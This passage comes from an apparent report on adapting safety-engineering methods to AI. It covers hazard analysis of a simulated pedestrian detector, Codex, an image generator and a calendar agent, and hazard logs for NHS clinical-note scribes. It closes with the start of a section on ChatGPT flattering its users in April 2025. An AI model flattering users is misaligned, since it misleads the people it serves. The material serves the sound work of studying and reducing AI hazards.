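| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

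The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the driving tests took about 52 milliseconds to process, roughly half the time allowed. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement.

The row on sequences makes that doubtful. The written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%, and SMIRK with its cage scored 2.3%. Neither version meets the full list of requirements as written, because the detector alone has too many false positives and the version with the cage has too many repeated misses. The mismatch in limits may only be a paperwork error, but a trace should catch such errors, and this one concerns the hazard with the higher severity.

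The cage let no plain shapes through and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Many of the false positives were real pedestrians, because the tests counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the true one by less than half. A badly drawn box around a child was therefore a false positive, even though braking would have been correct.

Of the 2,762 additional misses that the cage caused, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that distance. The miss rate for him would then be about 9%, above the 7% limit that SMIRK meets on average. A likely reason is that the cage's training images included no one dressed like him. Borg and colleagues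 treated children as the most troublesome group and checked the limits for them separately, finding that SMIRK missed 0.81% of the images of children within 50 metres.

Results for the worker were better in the driving tests, where the car avoided him in all four of his scenarios. The tests included 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. The pedestrian scenarios were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The engineers also ran each scenario with small random changes. The car always braked for a pedestrian at the first opportunity and never braked for a shape.

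The car still hit two pedestrians in the 25 basic scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which struck them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, the car braked from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before impact. Both count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, which is sometimes too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Preventing the harm would take a different requirement, perhaps on the car's speed.

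### What a simulator can't settle

All of this evidence comes from synthetic images. In the simulator, objects appear on the road only if someone scripts them, and the scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The team could vary pedestrians' speed and distance at will, but the lack of unscripted variety is a serious weakness for testing everything else. The evidence on SMIRK's ghost braking comes from a handful of plain shapes, with no deer or wheelie bins. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

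The radar was simplified too. Every pedestrian returned the same signal, and every shape returned the signal of a sphere, so the driving tests might have gone differently with more realistic signals. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. A real-world version of SMIRK would need new data and new tests. The requirements would probably carry over better, as Borg and colleagues expect, because they describe the system's task rather than the simulated images.

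### Standards since SMIRK

When the team started, the car industry had no standard of its own for learned components, which is partly why the team turned to a university method. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which applies to safety-related systems with AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers wrong or inadequate outputs from the AI, systematic errors and random hardware faults, so it includes the kinds of problems covered by both older standards.

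The contents list of a late draft from ISO has separate parts on deriving safety requirements, designing thresholds and handling data, the same steps that SMIRK's team had to assemble from research papers. However, the specification concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO, does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a team building a pedestrian detector would probably still have to work out many of the specifics itself. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so it may also change soon.

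### Why the chain is harder to build for a general-purpose model

The survey *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as a method for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it, with safety requirements that always concern performance and robustness. AMLAS wasn't designed for chatbots, and a language model's training fits that description less neatly. A bigger obstacle is that several of SMIRK's steps from road hazard to training-data requirements depend on facts that don't exist for a general-purpose model.

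SMIRK's developers could call their data complete because the system's operational design domain (ODD) gave them a finite list of distances, speeds and angles to cover. A chatbot's users may ask about tax law, a rash or a broken boiler, in any language, and there is no agreed list of conversations to cover. The safety cage, which rejects unfamiliar objects, is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs makes sense for a system with one job, but people buy a general-purpose model largely because it can handle requests that nobody anticipated.

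The pedestrian-braking system also had a list of correct outputs. The simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the pedestrian, so the team could easily count misses once it had agreed how much the predicted and true boxes must overlap. No such list exists for advice on a divorce. Many replies would be acceptable, experts would disagree about some of them, and a reply that is fine for one person could harm another. Developers can still set narrow requirements, such as the earlier one on drug doses, but each covers a very small part of what the model does.

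*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) attributes the difficulty to context. Traditional safety engineers assess a product where people will use it. The same humanoid robot might need limits on its force if it works in a care home, and a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance if it works in a factory. Developers of general-purpose models mostly assess what their models can do, such as help someone build a bioweapon, without considering a particular use.

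ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. In McDermid and colleagues' experience, this is more complex than analysing an actual design, even for an electric motor. The engineers have to analyse every possible arrangement, such as one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

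A company that uses a language model for a single task can restore some of the context by defining the operating conditions, naming the hazards and setting limits, much as SMIRK's team did. But SMIRK's team also controlled its training data, while the company usually can't inspect or change the data behind the model. The developer can, but doesn't know the company's hazards. McDermid and colleagues argue for better traceability between developer and company, partly so that responsibility goes to whoever can act on it.

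## Image generators and tool-using agents: FMEA and STPA on generative AI

In 2021 OpenAI tried to analyse the hazards of Codex, a code-writing model whose uses it could not list in advance. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the method in more detail.

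### Codex: rating hazards without failure rates

OpenAI's team tested Codex's abilities before assessing its risks, because a risk assessment normally starts from a fair idea of what the system can do, and they didn't have one. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It was poor at writing code that runs several tasks at once, the kind that went wrong in the Therac-25. It also could not turn a high-level description of a large system, such as the requirements for an aircraft, into software.

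The team then defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. It rated the severity of each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), so a low number is worse, unlike in an FMEA. It rated likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), using a scale from a US military standard. A table converts each pair of ratings into a decision. For example, a hazard rated 2B is unacceptable and operations must stop, while one rated 2C is undesirable and senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

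Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample rows, shortened here:

| Hazard | Rating | Main controls | Rating with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex makes it easier to build weapons and other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex suggests code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies, blocked suggestions, better training data | 2C |
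| Codex adds more bugs to code that already contains bugs | 2B | Code-checking tools, targeted training | 2C |

In the first row, the controls lower the severity from catastrophic to major, which is odd because limiting requests would make a weapon harder to build without making it less deadly. The change has no practical effect, because 1E and 3E are both acceptable with management review. The "improbable" rating depended on Codex's limits at the time, so it would need rechecking for each more capable model. Khlaaf and colleagues recognised this and listed continuous evaluation as the way to verify the control.

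In the other two rows, the controls move the hazard from "probable" to "occasional", which allows work to continue with managers' approval instead of having to stop. However, Khlaaf and colleagues say it was still an open question how much each control would reduce the rating. The last column therefore lists expected ratings, and the decision to continue depends on reductions that nobody had measured.

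They recommended many controls that developers could introduce immediately. These included filtering the model's output, checking suggested code automatically, and highlighting that code or adding delays so that programmers would read it before accepting it. Longer-term ideas included removing software libraries useful for surveillance or deepfakes from the training data. The team did not rank the controls, and advised developers to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable given the cost.

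### STPA in four steps

The Codex analysis concentrated on what the model might produce, whereas Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, looked at the people and software around a model. They applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product as professional artists might use it, covering three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unsuitable prompts and pictures, and using the product to plan a film. They drew on published documents, workshops with 15 artists, and interviews with eight people who had built, tested or managed such products.

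STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands and receives feedback about the results. Unsafe commands can cause an accident even when every part works. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes the method in four steps.

Analysts start with losses and hazards. They list the system's stakeholders, what those people value, and how they could lose it. The artists and developers in Rismani and colleagues' study valued creativity, diversity and their reputations, among other things. For the data stage, the study derived three training-set hazards from this: harmful content, poor-quality pairs of pictures and text, and a lack of diversity. Negating a hazard gives a safety requirement, for example that the training set must not contain harmful content.

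The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback each controller gets. At the data stage, a "responsible ML" team, which deals with ethical and legal concerns, sets requirements for the product team. The product team designs the automatic filters and chooses their thresholds.

In the third step, analysts check each command for ways it could be unsafe. The car from the previous section shows the main ones. Its command to brake can be missing when a pedestrian is ahead, given when the road is clear, given too late, or stopped too soon. Analysts can check commands between people in the same way. Rismani and colleagues found that the responsible ML team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters, which could lead to all three hazards.

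The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command. A common reason is missing feedback. In the analysis of the finished product, the product team could set the wrong limits on the image model because it never saw the results from the filter that checked the pictures. Sending the team those results would fix this. Analysts then repeat the steps after the change, because a new control can introduce new problems.

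### What each method found

The two methods produced lists of similar length:

| Stage | FMEA | Example | STPA | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing data | 22 failure modes | A filter for non-English text removes new English words | 22 unsafe commands | Filtering requirements arrive too late |
| Adding filters | 14 | The prompt filter doesn't work on Arabic written in Latin letters | 16 | New filters aren't ready for the launch |
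| Making a film | 11 | The artist picks a picture that could harm its audience | 9 | The client sends the requirements late |

Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found a problem with new English words that they had not seen discussed elsewhere. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a filter that removes them could leave artists from those groups unable to generate what they describe.

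The FMEA of the data stage missed the problems between teams because its rows covered only the six steps of the filtering process, which did not include messages from one team to another. An analyst could add the handover as a step, but would first have to think of it, whereas STPA requires the diagram to show every command between teams.

FMEA was better at detail within a step. It made the analysts consider what would happen if each filter did nothing, caught too little, caught too much or did something unintended. It also gave each failure a risk priority number, although these numbers have the weaknesses that come from multiplying ranks. STPA does not estimate likelihood, so a team that has found 22 unsafe commands needs another way to decide which to deal with first.

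The study does not compare the two methods fairly. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The team checked its results against published research but did not test whether the failures occurred in a real product. The study is better evidence that both methods can find plausible problems without much knowledge of the model. The team did not apply either method to the model's internals, because it found such a model hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

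Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA because the relationships between parts of a system are often harder to change later than the parts. Mylius (2025) also applied STPA to frontier AI.

### From a leaked appointment to an enforceable rule

STPA suits AI agents because their tool calls are commands. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traces one hazard to a rule that ordinary software could enforce.

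Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. Although there is no attacker and every tool works, the agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

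| Link | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | Colleagues learn private medical information |
| Hazard | Emails about one event can contain private details of another |
| Unsafe command | Send Bob an email that mentions the appointment |
| Cause | The agent has read the details of every event when it writes the email |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential details of the event, and private information only if the user authorises it |
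| Rule | Event details are private to anyone not attending that event, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Change proposed | Separate software checks each tool call before it runs |
| Evidence | An automated search of a simplified model finds no leak |
| Still open | Building the checking software and getting reliable labels on the data |

The requirement would be hard to enforce as it stands because someone has to judge what counts as private. A second language model could check each outgoing email, but it might miss that an appointment's title is sensitive, or block harmless messages. The rule avoids that judgement by treating everything about the medical appointment as private from Bob because he isn't attending, as it would for a haircut. The software only needs to know who is attending each event and where the information in the email came from.

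This technique is called information flow control. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything derived from it inherits a label that is at least as strict. Language models make this difficult because the results of different tools usually end up in the same text, where any of them can influence what the model writes next. If the agent writes "a health matter came up", the software has to treat those words as private even though they don't appear in the calendar.

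Doshi and colleagues also require the agent to tell attendees promptly when an event changes. The corresponding rule requires one email to every attendee directly after each update. Like the pedestrian detector's two hazards, the privacy and notification requirements are in tension. The simplest way to prevent leaks is to block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events, but the agent needs that list to find clashes, so it could never notify anyone. A less drastic option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. The developer could also let emails that follow an approved template go out without further checks.

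Users can confirm doubtful cases, but they stop paying attention to the requests if they get too many. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose asking users only when a decision could lead to a real loss. Their four types of rule forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking, or make it wait for the user's approval.

These checks depend on the tools' labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on the labels for tools it built itself, but a supplier on an open market could label private data as public, and the checks would let it through.

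To test the rules, the team described the system in Alloy, a language for modelling software in formal logic. Alloy's analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data leaked into an email, but it found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the people involved while following the rules. This matters because an agent that does nothing would also pass the leak test.

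This is stronger evidence than a few hundred test conversations, but it covers only a simplified description of the agent and sequences within the limit. The team had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. Doshi and colleagues also restrict their approach to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything.

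### Do failure lists name causes or symptoms?

Analysing a single agent this way takes time, so a ready-made list of failures is attractive. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) offers one called AI-FMEA, with 12 failure modes that include overconfidence, unsafe actions, corrupted memory and information lost as agents pass work to each other. For each failure mode, it gives typical causes, signs that could reveal it, and controls. It also shows whether the failure arises in a component, in the agent's cycle of planning and acting, in its behaviour, or in a network of agents and the way people govern that network.

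The table is more of a starting point for an FMEA than a finished one, because it has no column for effects and no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Severity depends on what the system is for, so a general table can't include a score for it. Occurrence is hard to score even for a particular system, because developers seldom publish how much people use their agents, and without that information a count of failures can't be turned into a rate.

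Pan and colleagues use data on self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019 to show why failure counts need to be adjusted for use. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. An analyst who scored occurrence from the raw counts would have ranked the companies in the wrong order. No comparable public record for AI agents includes both their failures and their hours of use.

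In general, the "typical causes" column and Codex's hazard table explain causes outside the model better than causes inside it. For unsafe actions, the column lists excess permissions and having no way to undo a change, and a developer can fix either and test the result. For unsound reasoning, it lists "unjustified leaps" and "invented premises", which describe unsound reasoning without explaining it, as if the kettle's FMEA gave "contacts stayed closed" as the cause of a stuck cutout. Codex's table gives a programmer's faulty code as the trigger for more faulty code, which identifies when the problem happens but not why the model continues the mistake.

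*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) addresses the confusion between symptoms and causes. It sorts 397 failures from research literature and 1,196 from GitHub into 65 types. It also records when in the process each failure arose, which of the agent's abilities it involved, and whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible.

A failed tool call shows why that is useful. The agent may have invented a wrong input, or sent a correct one to an outside service that was unavailable. The service may also have returned a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. The user sees much the same error each time, but each cause needs a different repair. The largest group of GitHub failures was 771 cases in which something went wrong as the agent carried out actions. The main cause was outside the agent in 61% of these cases and in the agent in 39%, so a developer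 who always retrained the model would often leave the main cause unfixed.

Li and colleagues examined 50 of these cases more closely and found a visible fix in 17. All ten with outside causes were fixed outside the agent. Of the seven caused by the agent, four were fixed in the agent and three by changing the configuration, surrounding framework or documentation. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the labels usually identify the right part of the system.

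Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still don't identify root causes. The label "The agent invented a wrong input" doesn't show whether the tool's instructions were ambiguous or the model had seen too few examples in training. As with the doorbell, the company running the agent can treat the wrong input as a cause, while the model's developer treats it as a symptom.

The taxonomy can't supply the missing occurrence scores either. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the cases from research but 0.7% of those from GitHub, while failures of outside services and tools made up 2.8% of the research cases and 26.3% of the GitHub ones. This may be because programmers report the failures they can see, and a broken connection is easier to see than a bad plan. People also disagree about the labels. When a second person independently classified a sample of GitHub failures, agreement on the failure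 type was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Analyst time and missing hazards

Each of the six analyses of the image generator took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or about 60 to 72 hours in total, excluding workshops and interviews. The results were only illustrative. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked on STPA part-time for five months and found defects whose correction would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If that estimate is right, the effort was small compared with the harm it could have prevented, although it is easier to see in hindsight which defects would have mattered. Hong and colleagues think software teams outside traditional safety-critical fields rarely use these methods mainly because the methods take time and the teams lack expertise.

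A more basic objection is that no amount of effort can prove a list of failures complete. The results depend on where analysts draw the boundary of the system and what they assume about it. Li and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 69 failures from later research, and 68 fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but some of the types are catch-alls, which makes a fit easier. Analysts could also know every general type of failure and still miss the specific failure that matters in a particular product.

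Formal proof doesn't solve this problem. The Alloy analysis can show that the calendar agent won't break the rules on privacy and notification, but the agent could still delete an important meeting and correctly notify everyone. The analysis would detect this only if someone had written a rule against it.

Language models could help analysts search more widely for hazards with less effort. An early attempt, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), used ChatGPT in an STPA of an emergency-braking system and one other system. It compared several ways for people and the model to work together and found that the approach had potential, but described its findings as preliminary.

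Hong and colleagues later used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholder groups, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model took a few minutes to go through the losses and cost less than two dollars. With its help, they merged the hazards into 50. They said they would not have anticipated one of these, that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

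The team then picked three of the 50 hazards to illustrate the remaining steps: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. It did not pick the hazard that could send a hiker into a storm. The lack of a dashboard is also more a missing control than a hazard, so people may need to sort a model's long list as well as shorten it.

The later steps were useful, though. When the team analysed its own plan for a dashboard, it noticed that nothing ensured anyone would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after too many alerts. Hong and colleagues still want people to judge which suggestions are relevant.

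*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes free software that uses language models to draft lists of unsafe commands and loss scenarios, and links the analysis to the software being analyzed. A human expert found most of the drafts correct and useful. Such a review can catch wrong entries but reveals little about missing ones, and a missing hazard is usually the more dangerous mistake. A fluent, mostly correct draft might also discourage an engineer from looking for missing hazards.

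The analysis tool can itself contribute to an accident, since an engineer may rely on an analysis that omits a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to such a tool. The control structure includes the language model, the software that validates and votes on its output, the gate that releases the finished analysis, and the engineer on call. The paper derives 29 principles for the tool, each enforced at a specific point in its code. This constrains the tool more strongly than instructions in a prompt would, but the list of ways the tool could fail is no easier to prove complete than any other. If copies of one model cast the votes, they may all miss the same hazard, another common-cause failure.

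## Clinical note-writing: a hazard log for a language model

The teams that analysed Codex and the image generator did so voluntarily, but makers of health software in England have to follow a national standard, DCB0129. It requires them to keep a hazard log, and NHS buyers routinely check that they comply, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the hospitals and GP surgeries that use the software. Both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Companies that build health products on general-purpose language models therefore have to document the hazards in a format that predates those models.

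One such product, the ambient scribe, records a consultation and transcribes it, and a language model then drafts the clinical note from the transcript. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before it goes into the patient's record, because a mistake there could mislead whoever treats the patient next.

### The log, field by field

A hazard log has a row for each hazard, and the columns vary a little between organisations. The table below shows one row from an invented example, with the columns listed vertically.

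| Field | What it records | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The dangerous state | The saved note omits a medicine that the patient takes |
| Cause | Each way it could come about | The model drops a medicine mentioned in passing; the transcript garbles the name; the doctor misses the gap |
| Effect on the patient | The harm that could follow | Another doctor doesn't know that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and prescribes ibuprofen; the patient bleeds seriously |
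| Severity | How bad the harm could be | Major (one patient could die) |
| Likelihood | How probable it is before further controls | Medium |
| Existing controls | Protection that is there anyway | Doctors learn to ask about current medicines before prescribing |
| Further controls | Protection added for this product | The prompt requires a list of all medicines and doses; the doctor confirms the list before saving |
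| Remaining risk | Severity and likelihood with those controls | Major, low |
| Owner | Who is responsible for each control | The maker's product lead for the prompt; the surgery's clinical lead for the doctor's check |
| Evidence | Proof that the controls work | Tests on 100 consultations that mention a medicine; monthly audits of saved notes |

The further controls lower the likelihood but not the severity.

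The term "existing controls" causes the most confusion. Safehand, a training company, points out in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that the standard doesn't define the term, while the official guidance describes measures that are already in place and will stay there. If the guidance is read literally, a new safeguard becomes an existing control as soon as it goes live, so it lowers the initial risk instead of the remaining risk. Safehand counts ordinary clinical practice and training as existing controls, and everything else as additional.

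A doctor's check of the draft could be listed as either an existing control or a further one. Doctors have always been responsible for their notes, but checking a machine's draft is a different task from writing a note. If the maker lists the check as an existing control, the hazard starts with a low rating and nobody has to prove that the check works. The illustration therefore lists it as a further control, which needs an owner and evidence that it works.

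Each log also needs a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. The officer reviews the risks, makes sure the organisation manages them before the software goes into use, and signs it off. The product maker has one, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells each organisation adopting a scribe to assign one too. The job continues after launch. For the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a public log for a set of health-data specifications, the officer has to approve every version as accurate and appropriate. With a scribe, the officer has to vouch for hazard likelihoods that depend on a model they usually can't inspect.

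### Errors in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, collected the kind of data required to fill in the likelihood and evidence fields. They all worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product.

They ran 18 experiments, which differed mostly in the prompt or the sequence of steps. Each produced notes from 25 consultation transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. The only language model they tested was a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

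Fifty doctors checked the results. Two doctors went through each note and transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. An error of either kind was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

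| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Of the hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 contradicted a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that the transcript didn't support. Asgari and colleagues found the contradictions most concerning, because a later reader may not be able to tell which version is true. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, where the clinician's colleagues look for instructions.

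Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but the totals matter more for a hazard log. Omissions are probably also harder for a doctor to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The 1.47% figure combines results from good and bad prompts, and one of the 18 sets consisted of notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it is not the error rate of any product. It is also low compared with other research. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, a review of 30 studies of medical summaries found hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

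The doctors checked the notes against transcripts, not recordings. If a scribe's speech recognition mistranscribed "warfarin", they would count a note that repeated the mistake as correct. The study therefore couldn't measure one cause of the hazard in the sample entry.

### What changed the error counts

Asgari and colleagues used each result to decide what to try next. The table compares three pairs of experiments, with 25 notes in each experiment.

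| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt: new template and style rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Workflow: extract facts first, then write the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Prompt: stricter rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 (major and minor) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The new prompt in the first row required the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. It also required the model to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose, and to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. It left out the old prompt's statement that every decision was "life or death". Because the template changed at the same time, the comparison can't show which edit helped.

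In the workflow change in the second row, the model first broke the transcript into a list of short facts, then wrote the note from the list. This made every kind of error more common, and the team abandoned it before the clinical safety assessment. The change had seemed sensible, and a maker could easily have entered it in the log as a further control.

The fall from 61 major omissions to none is too large to be chance, but the fall from four major hallucinations to one could be. The team compared its prompts on the same consultations it used to improve them, so a prompt may do worse on new patients. SMIRK's developers guarded against this problem by keeping separate images for the final test.

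As with the kettle's cutouts, a short run without a failure proves little, because zero failures in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of about one note in nine. Asgari and colleagues define a "low" likelihood as under 10% and a "very low" one as under 1%. So 25 notes without a failure aren't quite enough to support a "low" rating, and a "very low" rating would take about 300.

They also conclude that the model made fewer errors with their best prompts than people do, based on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. But when clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts in this experiment, their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

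### Repairs that the product maker can't make

These experiments changed only things that a product maker controls. Other causes in the log need action from someone else:

| Cause | Repair | Who can make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt doesn't ask for every medicine | Add a rule | Product maker |
| An extra step loses facts | Remove the step | Product maker |
| The doctor approves a draft without checking it | Training, a confirmation screen and audits | Hospital or surgery, with the product maker |
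| Speech recognition fails on some accents | Train on more speech of that kind | Owner of the speech model |
| The language model invents facts despite the prompt | Further training | Owner of the language model |

The last row describes what happened in the study. Both of the best prompts told the model to include only information from the transcript, but their 50 notes still contained three major hallucinations. Reducing these further may require retraining, but the company that sells the scribe can't retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model on their own examples, customers can't change its original training.

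A product maker could fine-tune a model with publicly available weights, although it would then have to do the retraining and testing itself. Otherwise it can change models, restrict what the product writes or strengthen the human check. It shouldn't list "the supplier will improve the model" as a control, because it can't make that happen.

Most scribes therefore depend heavily on the doctor to catch errors. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it, but also lists overreliance on the product as a risk. Asgari and colleagues counted the errors in drafts but not how many of them doctors missed, so their study provides no evidence that this review works. A maker could test the review by planting omissions in drafts and counting how many the doctors find.

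The standards divide duties between the maker of the health product and the organisation using it, with no obvious place for the owner of a general-purpose model. Makers can also use their hazard logs to transfer risks to the organisations using their products. A *Clinical Safety Case Report* for an NHS standard on personal care plans describes a hazard workshop that identified which risks to transfer to the organisations implementing the standard. A hospital that receives such a risk can train its doctors, but it has even less influence over the model than the product maker has. Yet NHS England warns that liability for harm to a patient may fall on the NHS organisation if no other party is clearly liable or the supplier lacks sufficient cover. It advises organisations to settle these responsibilities in their contracts.

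### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose OpenAI replaces the model behind a scribe and the product maker changes nothing. The hazard in the sample entry is still a missing medicine, and the patient could still bleed to death. But the likelihood, remaining risk and evidence all describe the old model. The prompt is still a control, but nobody knows how well the new model follows it.

The new model may well be better overall, and a GPT-4 version from 2023 is a poor guide to current models. But a model that is better on average can still introduce a new problem. Asgari and colleagues found that a later version of their prompt produced fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the original. A model update could have a similar effect, and doctors who had learned to look for missing facts might not be checking for invented ones.

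NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers call for a log with version control or timestamps. These show when each entry was made, but the maker also needs to record which model version produced the evidence for it. When a new version arrives, the maker can then reopen every entry that relies on tests of the old one. The maker can often keep using the old version while it repeats those tests, but only until the model's supplier withdraws it.

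Repeating the tests need not be very expensive. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, so two checks of 300 notes would cost £3,000, plus the senior clinicians' time. However, £5 is a low rate for comparing a note with a transcript of about 110 sentences, and Asgari and colleagues consider human checking unsustainable for large amounts of data. They suggest that a second language model could screen the notes while clinicians check a sample, though both models could miss the same errors (a common-cause failure).

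Monitoring gives organisations a later chance to notice a change. NHS England wants them to collect and analyse data independently of the manufacturer, and to agree terms for software updates in the contract. An audit can find an omitted medicine only if the recording or transcript still exists, so deleting these quickly to protect patients' privacy makes such omissions harder to detect.

### Guidance and the next version of the standards

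NHS England first issued its guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The second version refers buyers to a national registry of suppliers and their safety documents. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. The guidance warns that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to count as a medical device and so be subject to further rules on registration and monitoring.

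Makers and buyers still have little official help with the hazard log itself. The second version of the guidance promised templates, including hazard logs, for early 2026. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lists example hazard logs among the support planned for 2026 and 2027.

NHS England is reviewing the standards. In 11 focus groups it held in 2025, participants identified AI governance as a critical gap. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked respondents whether the guidance on applying the standards should cover AI, and whether the standards should extend to links with third-party systems and to risks that pass from one system to another.

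A revision could also have more legal force. Health and care bodies currently need only "have regard to" the standards, but changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT providers. It isn't yet clear whether such a requirement would apply to a company that supplies only the underlying model.

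## GPT-4o's flattery: tracing a failure to a reward signal

Unlike the maker of an ambient scribe, which can't retrain the language model it buys, OpenAI can retrain its own models. So when ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, the company could look for the cause in the training itself. Its two published accounts of the incident explain in detail how its checks missed the problem but give less evidence about what caused it.

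### Four days in April

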